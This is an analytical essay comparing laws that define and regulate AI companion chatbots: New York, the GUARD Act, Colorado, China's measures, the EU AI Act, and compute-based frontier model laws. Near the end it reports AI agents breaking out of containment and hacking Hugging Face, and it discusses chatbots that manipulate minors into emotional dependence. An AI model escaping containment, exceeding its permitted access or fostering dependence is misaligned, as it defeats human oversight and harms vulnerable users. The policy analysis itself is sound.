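The persona app fits article 47's description because its character remembers the user, asks how they are feeling and talks about their life. The operator must therefore provide the crisis protocol and the reminders unless it removes one of those behaviors. Under S9051B, a persona with a human name, a temperament and a continuing relationship with the user breaks several rules. Without those features the operator would have little to sell to teenagers, so it would almost certainly exclude minors. The developer that licensed out the model has no duties under either law unless it also provides the app to users.

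Article 47 probably doesn't cover the assistant, particularly if its developer markets it for work and study. The assistant comes closer to meeting the definition if it asks in March whether the user still feels nervous about something they mentioned in January. S9051B clearly covers it, because it will discuss anything. The developer would have to stop it from using personal details that a minor shared in January when they talk again in March, though it isn't clear what counts as personal. A teenager's anxiety surely does, but trouble with fractions might not. If it does, the assistant would be a worse tutor, because it couldn't use what it had learned about which topics a student finds difficult.

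Article 47 may or may not cover the coach app. If the app opens each day by asking how anxious the user feels and mentions last week's panic attack, it shows all three behaviors, but its operator could argue that it simulates a course of exercises and not a human relationship. That argument would not help under S9051B, and with minors the app could not ask its daily question, recall the panic attack or imply that it is their coach. It could still answer an anxious 15-year-old who asked how to breathe through an attack, as long as it treated each day's conversation as the first.

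## Other ways to define the category: the GUARD Act, Colorado and China

New York's second law defines nearly every chatbot as an AI companion. Colorado regulates conversational AI in general, which covers almost as many products without using the term "companion". The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Congress, and a set of Chinese rules are meant to distinguish companions from ordinary assistants, which is difficult when people tell an ordinary assistant about their loneliness.

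### The GUARD Act and the maker's intent

The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for everyone under 18. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on October 28, 2025, with sponsors from both parties. Operators would have to check every user's age and block minors.

The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) prints both the original text and the version a committee later substituted. The original defined a companion as a chatbot that gave human-like responses and was "designed to encourage or facilitate the simulation of interpersonal or emotional interaction," friendship, or therapeutic communication.

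The weakness of this test is that the operator produces most of the evidence about its own purpose. Suppose the persona app's operator renames its characters "writing partners," advertises the app as interactive fiction and stops using the word "companion" in its documents, but users keep talking to the same characters every night. A prosecutor would have to prove that the operator still designed them for companionship. The FDA could look past the new labels under its regulation on intended use. The GUARD Act had no such rule, although a court might reason the same way.

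The word "facilitate" would have helped the prosecutor, because a good memory and a warm manner facilitate emotional interaction however a product is advertised. But it also made the definition very broad. The digital rights group EFF argued that the original bill could cover ChatGPT, customer service bots and even the summaries in search engines. The makers of ordinary assistants therefore had reason to worry, even though a companion app with careful lawyers might have escaped the definition.

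### The amended GUARD Act

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on April 30, 2026, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The committee sent an amended text to the full Senate on May 11. The House version, as published by the U.S. Congress, keeps the "designed to" wording, so the two chambers are working from different definitions.

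The Senate's amended definition drops the maker's intent. A chatbot is now a companion if it simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction with the user in one of these ways:

- It persistently responds as if it felt affection for the user or attachment to them.
- It takes part in conversations in which the user makes emotional disclosures.
- It has a lasting persona and presents itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a "social entity."

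The persona app's operator could no longer take the app out of the category by calling it interactive fiction, because the new definition expressly includes fictional characters. The operator would have to change how the characters behave.

The committee changed much else:

| Subject | Original bill | Committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and age checks | Required for all chatbots | Required only for companions |
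| Reminder that the chatbot is an AI | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start |
| Who has the duties | Anyone who owns, operates or makes available a chatbot | Anyone who makes one publicly available to consumers |
| Maximum civil penalty per violation | $100,000 | $250,000 |

Someone who uses a chatbot only for spreadsheets might therefore avoid an age check, but only if the chatbot isn't classified as a companion. The classification now matters even more because, on the day the law took effect, operators would have to freeze every existing companion account until its owner proved they were an adult. If ChatGPT counted as a companion, all its American users would be locked out at once, including those who had never discussed their feelings with it.

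It is still unclear whether ChatGPT counts. Suppose a 16-year-old tells it that her parents are divorcing, and it replies with sympathy. She has made an emotional disclosure, but it is debatable whether one sympathetic reply simulates an emotional interaction, and whether the interaction must also be "sustained". EFF considers the new definition narrower than the old one but unclear in borderline cases. An operator that wanted to keep its teenage users could instruct its assistant to change the subject whenever they brought up their feelings. That might prevent some unhealthy attachments, but it could also cut off a teenager who was about to mention something serious.

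The bill also fits badly with medical device law. Every chatbot offered to consumers would have to state regularly that it does not provide medical or psychological services. The bill has no exception for chatbots that the FDA has authorized to treat depression, so one sold without a prescription would still have to tell users that it does not provide such services.

ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) argues that most young people use companions as a tool and don't mistake them for friends. It also argues that strict age checks endanger adults' privacy, while young people can easily get around many of the looser ones. The Alliance for a Better Future, a supporter quoted by Rep. Foushee's office (2026), replies in effect that the danger is that one chatbot can be a tutor, confidant, therapist and companion at once. This is a good reason to regulate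 general assistants but a poor one to ban them for minors, because a ban would also take away the tutor.

### Colorado's law on conversational AI

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the Chatbot Safety Act on May 29, 2026. The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) defines a covered system as one that is open to the general public and "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction" through adaptive text, images or sound. A chatbot can meet this definition without memory, a persona or warmth, and regardless of what its maker intended. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska take the same approach, according to Eichen's *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*.

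The words "adaptive" and "primarily" limit the definition. "Adaptive," which was missing from the Colorado General Assembly's first version of the bill, presumably excludes a phone company's scripted menu. "Primarily" could cause more trouble because general assistants increasingly work as agents that write software or fill in forms. A company might argue that its product primarily does tasks and uses conversation only to take instructions. That argument seems weak for ChatGPT today, but it would get stronger if assistants did more tasks with less conversation.

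Colorado's law exempts services limited to a "narrow and discrete topic." The April version of the bill also excluded certain health care uses, theme park chatbots that discuss only the park, and school tools that don't simulate companionship.

The most disputed exclusion was for chatbots inside other products. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reported in March 2026 that Colorado's bill was one of six that resembled an Oregon law but contained new limits. Five of the six, including Colorado's, exempted chatbots inside another service, which could have let Meta and Google avoid the rules for some popular products. Google supported three of the six bills, in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that in September technology companies were still seeking exemptions for key products.

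A Colorado Senate committee later proposed a narrower exclusion. Its amendment covers a feature within another application "that is not designed to simulate emotional companionship" and is neither conversational AI itself nor part of a social media platform. It is unclear whether these conditions describe the feature or the application. If they describe the feature, the exclusion removes only things that were never in the category. If they describe the application, an affectionate companion inside a shopping app could be excluded.

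### What Colorado's proposed rules add

Operators in Colorado must estimate users' ages, tell users that they are talking to an AI, and have a protocol for suicide and self-harm. For minors, they must also prevent sexually explicit content and simulated emotional dependence. They may not present a chatbot's output as equivalent to the services of a licensed professional. Tobey and colleagues note that this includes dietitians and lawyers as well as therapists. Most of these duties begin on January 1, 2027, and operators must report annually to the attorney general starting that July.

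On August 11, 2026, the attorney general's office proposed rules to fill in the details. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) explains what each one is for:

- Rules 2 and 8 define terms and clarify the exemptions.
- Rule 9 deals with methods of estimating age, and with how to decide whether an operator willfully ignored clear evidence that a user was a minor.
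- Rule 10 covers disclosures, and leaves operators room to improve them by testing whether users remain aware that they are talking to an AI.
- Rule 11 limits points and similar rewards that encourage minors to keep chatting. It requires "technically feasible" measures against prohibited content, but "reasonable" measures against emotional dependence.
- Rule 12 judges false claims of professional status by what a reasonable user would believe, and tries to separate them from role-play.
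- Rule 13 sets out what the annual report must contain.

Rule 12 would help with characters like Dr. Maya, the invented psychologist. A user who writes a scene set in her office knows it is fiction, but someone who finds her in a list of "experts" may not realize she is invented. The same statement from her could therefore be lawful in the scene but unlawful in the list.

Rule 8 may determine how much of the market the law covers. The Future of Privacy Forum asked the state to clarify the exemption for chatbots limited to a "narrow and discrete topic." A chatbot about one museum clearly qualifies, but one about health, money or relationships could discuss almost anything. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* scheduled a revised draft for September 23 and a hearing for October 26. The law firm Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases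 Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) warned that the August draft would create more work for companies than the statutes suggested.

### Is a wide scope with light duties worth it?

A broad definition like Colorado's closes the loopholes in New York's article 47. An operator can still claim an exclusion, but if it says its chatbot discusses only a narrow range of topics, an official can test that by asking the chatbot about something else. This is far easier than proving what a company intended.

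The burden depends on the duty. Colorado and Iowa require chatbots to remind users every three hours that they are talking to an AI, while Idaho and Nebraska require this only for minors, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*. The reminder may be pointless for someone planning a holiday, but it is very little trouble to provide. A suicide protocol is worth having in any open-ended chatbot, because people in danger confide in whatever they already use, as Adam Raine did. Estimating every user's age is a bigger imposition, though less intrusive than the proof of age that New York requires. An annual report could be a significant burden for a small company with a recipe bot.

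Colorado's signed law allows a penalty of $20,000 per violation, up from $1,000 in the first version of the bill. These figures come from *Colorado Now Has the Strongest Conversational AI Child Safety Law* (2026) by Healthier Colorado, which campaigned for the law.

A more serious problem is that duties mild enough for every chatbot may be too mild for an app that sells romance to lonely teenagers. Colorado lets minors use such an app if the operator takes the required precautions. Murray reported in *New Colorado law limits AI chatbot interactions with kids* that some advocates thought the final bill didn't go far enough. As in California, the "reasonable measures" standard could require more of such an app, but only if the attorney general enforces it that way. The broad scope seems justified for notices and crisis protocols. Restrictions as heavy as the GUARD Act's ban need a narrower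 category, even though companies will then try to avoid being classified in it.

### China's test of personality and emotional interaction

Chinese regulators published draft rules on human-like AI services on December 27, 2025. Five agencies issued the final Interim Measures on April 10, 2026, and the measures took effect on July 15. They cover services offered to the public in China that simulate a person's personality traits, thought patterns and communication style to provide ongoing emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

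A product must meet both parts of this test. A navigation app with a comedian's voice and jokes may simulate a personality, but it doesn't provide ongoing emotional interaction. A meditation timer may calm people down without simulating a personality.

The law firm Han Kun (2025) pointed out that the draft left it unclear whether purely factual conversation was excluded. The final Measures exclude services without ongoing emotional interaction, such as customer service, factual questions and answers, work assistants, education and scientific research. A general assistant used for those purposes is therefore outside the rules. But the exclusion seems to depend on what the service does, so calling a product a "work assistant" shouldn't be enough if it asks a lonely user about his day every evening. The Measures set no numerical limit on how much emotional conversation an assistant may have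 before it is covered.

They do offer a way to regulate part of a product. A provider must assess safety before it adds a human-like interaction feature to an existing service, so regulators could apply the rules to an assistant's companion mode but not to its translation tool. This works much better for a separate mode than for an assistant that gradually becomes a confidant.

Chinese regulators can keep the companion category fairly narrow because their 2023 rules already cover all generative AI services offered to the public. The provider of an assistant that falls outside the new Measures still has duties on training data, content moderation and complaints. Most American states have no such general law, which gives them more reason to define "companion" broadly, as New York did.

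The Measures place heavy duties on providers. They may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other human-like services. If a user seems likely to attempt suicide, the provider must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. Users who show signs of dependence must get a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. Providers also may not flatter users excessively or make them emotionally dependent. The same list of prohibitions covers content that endangers national security or violates "socialist core values," so the Measures serve political censorship as well as child safety. Another country could adopt the definition without the censorship rules.

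The maximum fine is about $30,000, far below the GUARD Act's maximum for a single violation. Officials can impose stronger penalties by halting new registrations or ordering a provider to stop offering the service. App stores must also check that a product has completed its assessment before they list it.

Regulators changed some duties after the consultation. The Cyberspace Administration of China's draft would have barred services that simulate an elderly user's relatives. Latham & Watkins list no such ban in the final text, which requires providers to guide elderly users and warn them about risks. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, an article in a Chinese university journal, Dong and Wang (2026) still find the definition imprecise and propose adding a list of covered services to the general description. They would also separate the duties of direct and indirect providers and use more than one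 criterion, including mental condition, to identify which users need protection.

### User numbers as a scope test

Under the Chinese Measures, a provider must submit a safety assessment before launch and another when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The rules apply whatever the number of users, so a companion app with 500 users has almost all the same duties as a large one. The Utah and Nebraska bills, by contrast, covered a chatbot only if it had at least a million monthly users.

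Audience size has advantages as a test. A company can't change it by rewriting an advertisement, it roughly tracks how many people a bad product could hurt, and it spares startups. But it doesn't measure how deeply people depend on the product, and a companion with 60,000 devoted users might do more harm than a weather bot with 2 million. Companies could also stay below the threshold by dividing their characters among several apps, unless regulators added the users together.

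User thresholds are hard to apply to a general assistant because it is unclear whom to count. ChatGPT easily passes any of these thresholds if every user counts. If only people who use it as a companion count, its operator has to classify private conversations to find them, and the count will depend on the classifier. Nobody knows the user numbers before launch, either. China's first assessment solves that problem for new products, and the later one checks whether precautions that worked for a few thousand people still work for many more. This is a more sensible use of user numbers than leaving every small companion app unregulated.

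### The three products under each design

| Scope test | Coach app | Assistant | Persona app |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act, original | Covered, since it offers therapeutic communication | Disputed | Covered, unless relabeling works |
| GUARD Act, amended | Probably covered | Unclear | Covered |
| Colorado | Covered, unless anxiety is a "narrow and discrete topic" | Covered | Covered |
| China | Covered if the coach has a human-like personality | Excluded for work and factual questions, unclear for regular emotional support | Covered |

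The coach app's operator could try to leave the GUARD Act's amended category by making the coach less human. If the app answered every worry with a numbered breathing exercise and no sympathy, it would hardly simulate an emotional interaction. The same change might take the app out of China's rules, but would make no difference in Colorado. The Colorado General Assembly's separate *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026) bars licensed professionals from letting AI communicate therapeutically with clients unless the professional takes part live. That restriction doesn't apply to the coach app because no professional is involved.

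The GUARD Act would bar the persona app's operator from serving American minors. In China the operator could serve minors if it provided a special mode and parental controls, and if no character acted as a partner or relative. The developer that licensed out the model would have had duties under the original GUARD Act if it counted as an owner of the chatbot, but the amended version applies only to whoever offers the app to consumers.

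### Will Congress override the states?

A federal law could override, or preempt, most of the American definitions. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. By November Republicans were trying again, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asking advisers to draft a federal law that would replace them but leave state protections for children in place. States largely ignored the warning and were regulating more six months later, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported.

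The administration also asked Congress to leave in place state rules that protect children from harmful chatbots, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). But Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* that by June 2026 the administration was negotiating to block state AI laws in exchange for a package of federal ones, including the Kids Online Safety Act and age verification. Such a deal could protect children in some ways and still replace the states' definitions of a companion.

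Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a different draft that month, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would override state laws "related to AI development" for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). That wording threatens state laws on frontier models more than companion laws, which mostly regulate the operator. But a company that has to retrain its model to meet New York's ban on flattery could argue that the ban regulates development. In September, Senate negotiators had another draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

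Even if Congress exempted child safety laws, only some of the state laws would survive. Adam's Law in California and New York's ban on companion features for minors would have the best chance. Illinois's ban on AI therapy, New York's article 47 and California's older suicide protocol apply to people of all ages, so a court might find that they aren't child safety laws. Colorado's act contains some rules for minors and others for users of all ages.

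The GUARD Act is gentler and leaves in force any state law "at least as protective" of chatbot users as the federal one. This test is harder to apply when the two laws differ in scope. Colorado's law covers far more products than the GUARD Act but lets minors use companions that the GUARD Act would ban. A judge could find either law more protective, depending on whether the judge gives more weight to the number of products covered or to the strength of the duties. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election, although the election could also bring a federal standard closer.

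## The EU AI Act, which uses both purpose and compute

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI products mainly by their purpose and general-purpose models by their capability. The provider of a companion app can therefore have very light duties even when the developer of its underlying model has heavy ones.

### Why a law about uses needed a chapter about models

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its draft of the Act in 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by use into unacceptable, high and limited risk, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Software that ranks job applicants, unlike a spam filter, was high-risk. The approach came from European product safety law, in which a manufacturer declares what its product is for, and that purpose determines the manufacturer's duties.

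General-purpose models did not fit this scheme. A developer that sold a model able to write any kind of text would have had almost no duties, because it did not intend the model for any of the listed uses. A small company that turned the model into a tool for ranking applicants would have been responsible for the training data, which it had never seen and could not change.

EU national governments were working on rules for general-purpose AI before ChatGPT's release, and they published their joint position six days after it, on December 6, 2022. The position would have applied some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems, but let a developer avoid them by excluding all high-risk uses in good faith. By June 2023 ChatGPT was famous, and the European Parliament wanted duties for developers of "foundation models" regardless of how the models were used. France, Germany and Italy objected that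 November and proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules. France had a promising young developer to protect in Mistral, as Germany did in Aleph Alpha.

The compromise of December 2023 put general-purpose models in a separate chapter, with fairly light duties for all of them and heavier duties for the most powerful, identified mainly by training compute.

### Banned practices

For products, the Act relies on "intended purpose," the use that the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current wording. A provider is whoever markets a system or model under its own name, and can be a developer or an operator. Unlike the FDA's test of intended use, the definition doesn't mention a product's design or the circumstances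 of its sale, so a company's own documents matter more.

According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, Article 5 bans nine practices outright, including social scoring and scraping faces from the internet. Two of the bans could apply to companions. One covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the other covers exploiting someone's age, disability, or particular social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system materially distorts a person's behavior, or is meant to, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

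If a chatbot character pleads with a lonely 14-year-old every time he tries to log off, and he stops going to school, that might well violate either ban. The operator could not use its harmless advertising as a defense, because a harmful effect is enough even if nobody intended it. But a warm manner and a good memory are not obviously manipulative, and when dependence builds up over months, it is hard to show which decision the chatbot distorted. The bans are therefore useful against the worst tactics but probably not much use against ordinary companionship that becomes harmful.

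The ninth ban, which took effect on December 2, 2026, covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A company may not market a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. It also may not market a system that lacks reasonable safeguards if the system's capabilities make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". An image generator sold for making birthday cards could therefore violate the ban if it lacked those safeguards. Legislators could write a similar rule for emotional dependence, which would resemble California's duty to take reasonable measures. They would first have to define the forbidden outcome, which is much harder for an unhealthy attachment than for a sexual image.

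### Why most companions are not high-risk

A system can become high-risk in two ways. The first is by having a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including hiring, education, credit, policing and migration. Companionship and therapy are not on the list. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that, under the Commission's draft guidance, a system can't be high-risk under Annex III unless its intended purpose matches a listed use. A companion app with a million users can therefore have fewer duties than a hiring program used by one small business.

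The list mostly concerns institutions that make decisions about people, such as whether to admit, hire or arrest them. A companion doesn't decide anything about its user. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses, but only within the eight existing areas, so adding companions would probably require new legislation.

One odd exception is that the list includes emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. A companion could therefore be high-risk if it analyzes a user's voice for signs of sadness, but not if it infers sadness from typed words.

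Second, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that certain EU product laws require an outside body to assess. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* notes that these laws include the medical device regulation. Rule 11 of that regulation puts most software for diagnosis or treatment in a class that needs outside certification, so an app sold to treat depression is normally high-risk under the AI Act. The same app sold for "everyday calm" may not be a medical device, and then it is not high-risk. This dependence on how an app is marketed is the main weakness of medical device law, and the AI Act inherits it.

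High-risk systems require independent assessment, a risk management system and registration, according to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. A therapy app's maker would have to satisfy both the AI Act and product law, although a 2026 amendment lets the Commission limit AI Act duties where product law already gives equivalent protection.

Below the high-risk level, Article 50 requires disclosure. A chatbot must let people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. Systems that generate text, images or sound must also mark their output so that software can detect it as artificial. These requirements apply to companions, therapy apps and assistants alike. For a typical companion app sold to adults, disclosure is the Act's main requirement.

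### How the Act identifies powerful models

The Act's chapter on models applies to any model that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission thought it impossible to list the tasks, so its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a rough criterion instead. A model meets it if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes about that many operations.

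The criterion has exceptions. A model trained with 10^24 operations is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and a versatile model is general-purpose even if its training compute is below the threshold. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) adds that smaller versions of a general-purpose model still count as general-purpose, so a developer can't leave the category by compressing its model.

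Developers of these models must document them for the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act exempts free, open-source models from the documentation duty under certain conditions. If a model poses "systemic risk," its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft and hacking, even if the model is open-source.

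A model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities," meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have these capabilities. According to the law firm Hannes Snellman, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of learning that it will. Developers plan training runs in advance, so the notice may be due before the model is finished.

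The Commission can also designate a model that stays below 10^25, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII lists what it should consider:

- The number of parameters, the training data and the training compute.
- The kinds of input and output, such as text, images or sound.
- Benchmark results, including how autonomous the model is and how easily it learns new tasks.
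- Its reach, which the Commission presumes to be high if at least 10,000 businesses in the EU use it.
- The number of registered end users.

A moderately powerful model could therefore qualify partly because many people rely on it. The number of users is more relevant than compute to the concern about chatbots that hundreds of millions of people use.

A developer can contest the presumption by showing that, given its capabilities, the model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. Such disputes will probably become more common, because "high impact" is relative to the best current models while the 10^25 threshold is fixed. An aging model can therefore stay above the threshold long after others have overtaken it, though the Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary. If the Commission has designated a model by decision, the developer can ask for a reassessment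 after six months but must give new reasons.

It is doubtful whether this chapter covers emotional harm. A systemic risk can include harm to public health, but it must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and flattery and dependence can arise with much weaker ones. The accompanying code of practice names harmful manipulation as one of four main risks, but the code mainly addresses influence on large populations or important decision-makers rather than an individual teenager's conversations.

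### The one-third rule

Operators often train a licensed or open model further. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act doesn't specify when this makes the operator responsible for the model. The Commission filled this gap with a rule that a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that trained the original.

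The limit for the invented coach app, whose model took 10^24 operations to train, is about 3.3 × 10^23 operations. If that model has 10 billion parameters and the operator trains it on therapy conversations totaling 100 million word fragments, the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per fragment gives 6 × 10^18 operations, about 1/55,000 of the limit. The limit for the persona app is 10^25 operations.

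The rule spares small companies from duties they could hardly meet, and it makes sense if the worry is that further training could make a model much more powerful. But it is a poor measure of how much a model's behavior has changed. A little training could turn a reserved model into a clingy one, and an operator can do much the same with a system prompt, which requires no training.

### Can terms of use protect the developer?

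Under Article 25, a company that changes an AI system's purpose to a high-risk one takes on all the duties of a high-risk provider. This would apply to a company that renames a general assistant and sells it as a treatment for depression. The original developer is no longer responsible for that version as its provider. However, under the 2026 wording in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the developer must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give the company access for testing.

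A developer can avoid this duty to help by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. It still has its duties under the chapter on models, and the exclusion doesn't determine whether its own assistant is already high-risk.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats high-risk uses as intended if a developer presents its assistant as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude them. Forbidding those uses in the terms of use is not enough if the company's advertising or examples promote them. For instance, a ban on hiring decisions wouldn't suffice if the developer published a video of a manager using the assistant to rank applicants. The draft isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

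A vague or hypocritical exclusion would therefore fail, but a clear one repeated in all the company's materials would probably work, even if the developer knew that some customers ignored it. That seems fair for hiring, because an employer that ignores the exclusion can become responsible under Article 25. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the Brussels think tank CERRE, similarly stresses that companies must anticipate when a new use will bring new duties.

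Therapy is different because the user often changes the purpose. When someone with panic attacks starts using a general assistant as a therapist, no company has relabeled or resold anything, and the Act places no duties on people who use AI for personal reasons. The draft's broad reading of purpose may not cover this use either, because therapy software is high-risk only if it is a medical device, and the preamble to the medical device regulation excludes general-purpose software. An assistant sold without restrictions could therefore be high-risk because it might be used to mark exams, but not because suicidal people confide in it.

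### The dates after the 2026 changes

The EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026 through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27. One reason was that the technical standards companies need for compliance were late. European Parliament Research gives these dates:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The original eight bans |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
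| August 2, 2026 | Most other rules, including disclosure, and fines for model developers |
| December 2, 2026 | The ban on sexual images, and marking of output by certain older systems |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules for regulated products, including medical devices |

The rules for listed uses had been due in August 2026 and those for products in August 2027. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that they mainly bought time. For chatbots, the delay means the capability-based rules are already in force but the heaviest purpose-based rules are not.

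### The proposal on AI companions

On September 17, 2026, the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which would regulate companions directly. Providers of companions that minors can use would have to avoid features and behavior that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). The same duty would apply to "general conversational chatbots," so a company could not avoid it by calling its product an assistant. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors (Euractiv, *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*).

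This scope is about as broad as that of New York's second law, but the duty is narrower. New York bans chatbots from remembering personal details or asking unprompted emotional questions when the user is a minor, whether or not this does any harm. The EU proposal would allow a chatbot to remember a peanut allergy, since that is unlikely to make a child dependent. But someone has to predict dependence, and Roeingh asks how a provider can test for a harm that may emerge only over time. A four-week trial like the one by MIT and OpenAI could provide some evidence, but few companies could run one before every update, and experimenting on children would raise ethical problems.

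The Commission followed this on November 11 with the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that would place nearly twenty new duties on digital services. The proposal relies heavily on the KIDS Act, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Both acts are still proposals, and Parliament and the national governments may change them considerably. Because the KIDS Act protects only minors, adults who become dependent on an AI companion would still have to rely mainly on the AI Act's bans.

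### Both layers applied to the three products

| Product | Rules based on purpose | Rules based on the model | Proposed KIDS Act, if minors can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coach app | High-risk if sold as a treatment, otherwise disclosure | General-purpose model, below the systemic-risk threshold | Probably covered |
| Assistant | Disclosure, and possibly high-risk if its developer doesn't exclude listed uses | Systemic risk presumed | Covered |
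| Persona app | Disclosure, unless it manipulates users harmfully or analyzes their voices for emotion | Systemic risk presumed, but the duties fall on the model's developer | Covered |

The coach app runs on the weakest model but could have the heaviest product duties. If its operator sells it as a treatment for anxiety, medical device law already applies, and the AI Act's high-risk rules will apply from August 2028. The company that released the open model the app uses has only the lighter model duties, and the operator doesn't take on those duties by giving the model a little extra training.

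The assistant's developer must assess and reduce systemic risks because its model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, three times the threshold. The persona app uses the same model, so this work may make its characters somewhat safer too, but the developer would mainly look for dangers such as help with cyberattacks. The app's operator decides how affectionate the characters are and whether they beg users to stay. For adult users, the operator's main duty is to disclose that the characters are artificial.

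## Frontier model laws based on training compute

California and New York have enacted frontier model laws with a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Neither law's scope test depends on what people use a model for, such as coding or companionship.

### Where the number came from

President Biden introduced the threshold in an executive order on October 30, 2023. Developers training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department how they protected it from theft and how it performed in safety tests. The research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the requirement was meant for future, larger models. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was only 10^23, because a fairly small specialized model might help someone design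 a pathogen. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

By then State Senator Scott Wiener had put the 10^26 threshold into SB 1047, a California bill whose final version added a $100 million cost test. A covered developer would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut its model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a weapon causing mass casualties. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the bill would also have imposed duties on auditors and on companies that supply computing power. Under the text published by the California Legislature, a state agency would have had to update the definition of a covered model every year by regulation.

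### Newsom's veto

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He argued in his veto message that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for holding large models to strict standards even for basic tasks, while ignoring whether a system is deployed in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

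The argument about deployment is good for many harms, because suggesting recipes and counseling a suicidal teenager call for different precautions even if the same model does both. It is much weaker for the harms SB 1047 addressed, because someone who wants to make a nerve agent can ask a recipe assistant as easily as a laboratory tool, and a thief who copies a model can run it anywhere.

A model can also do damage before any customer uses it. In 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A test based on where OpenAI had deployed the agents would have helped little, because they acted outside that environment. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that, according to the state, the hack didn't meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, the law Newsom signed a year after vetoing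 SB 1047. Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047, which would have required reports of a model acting in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

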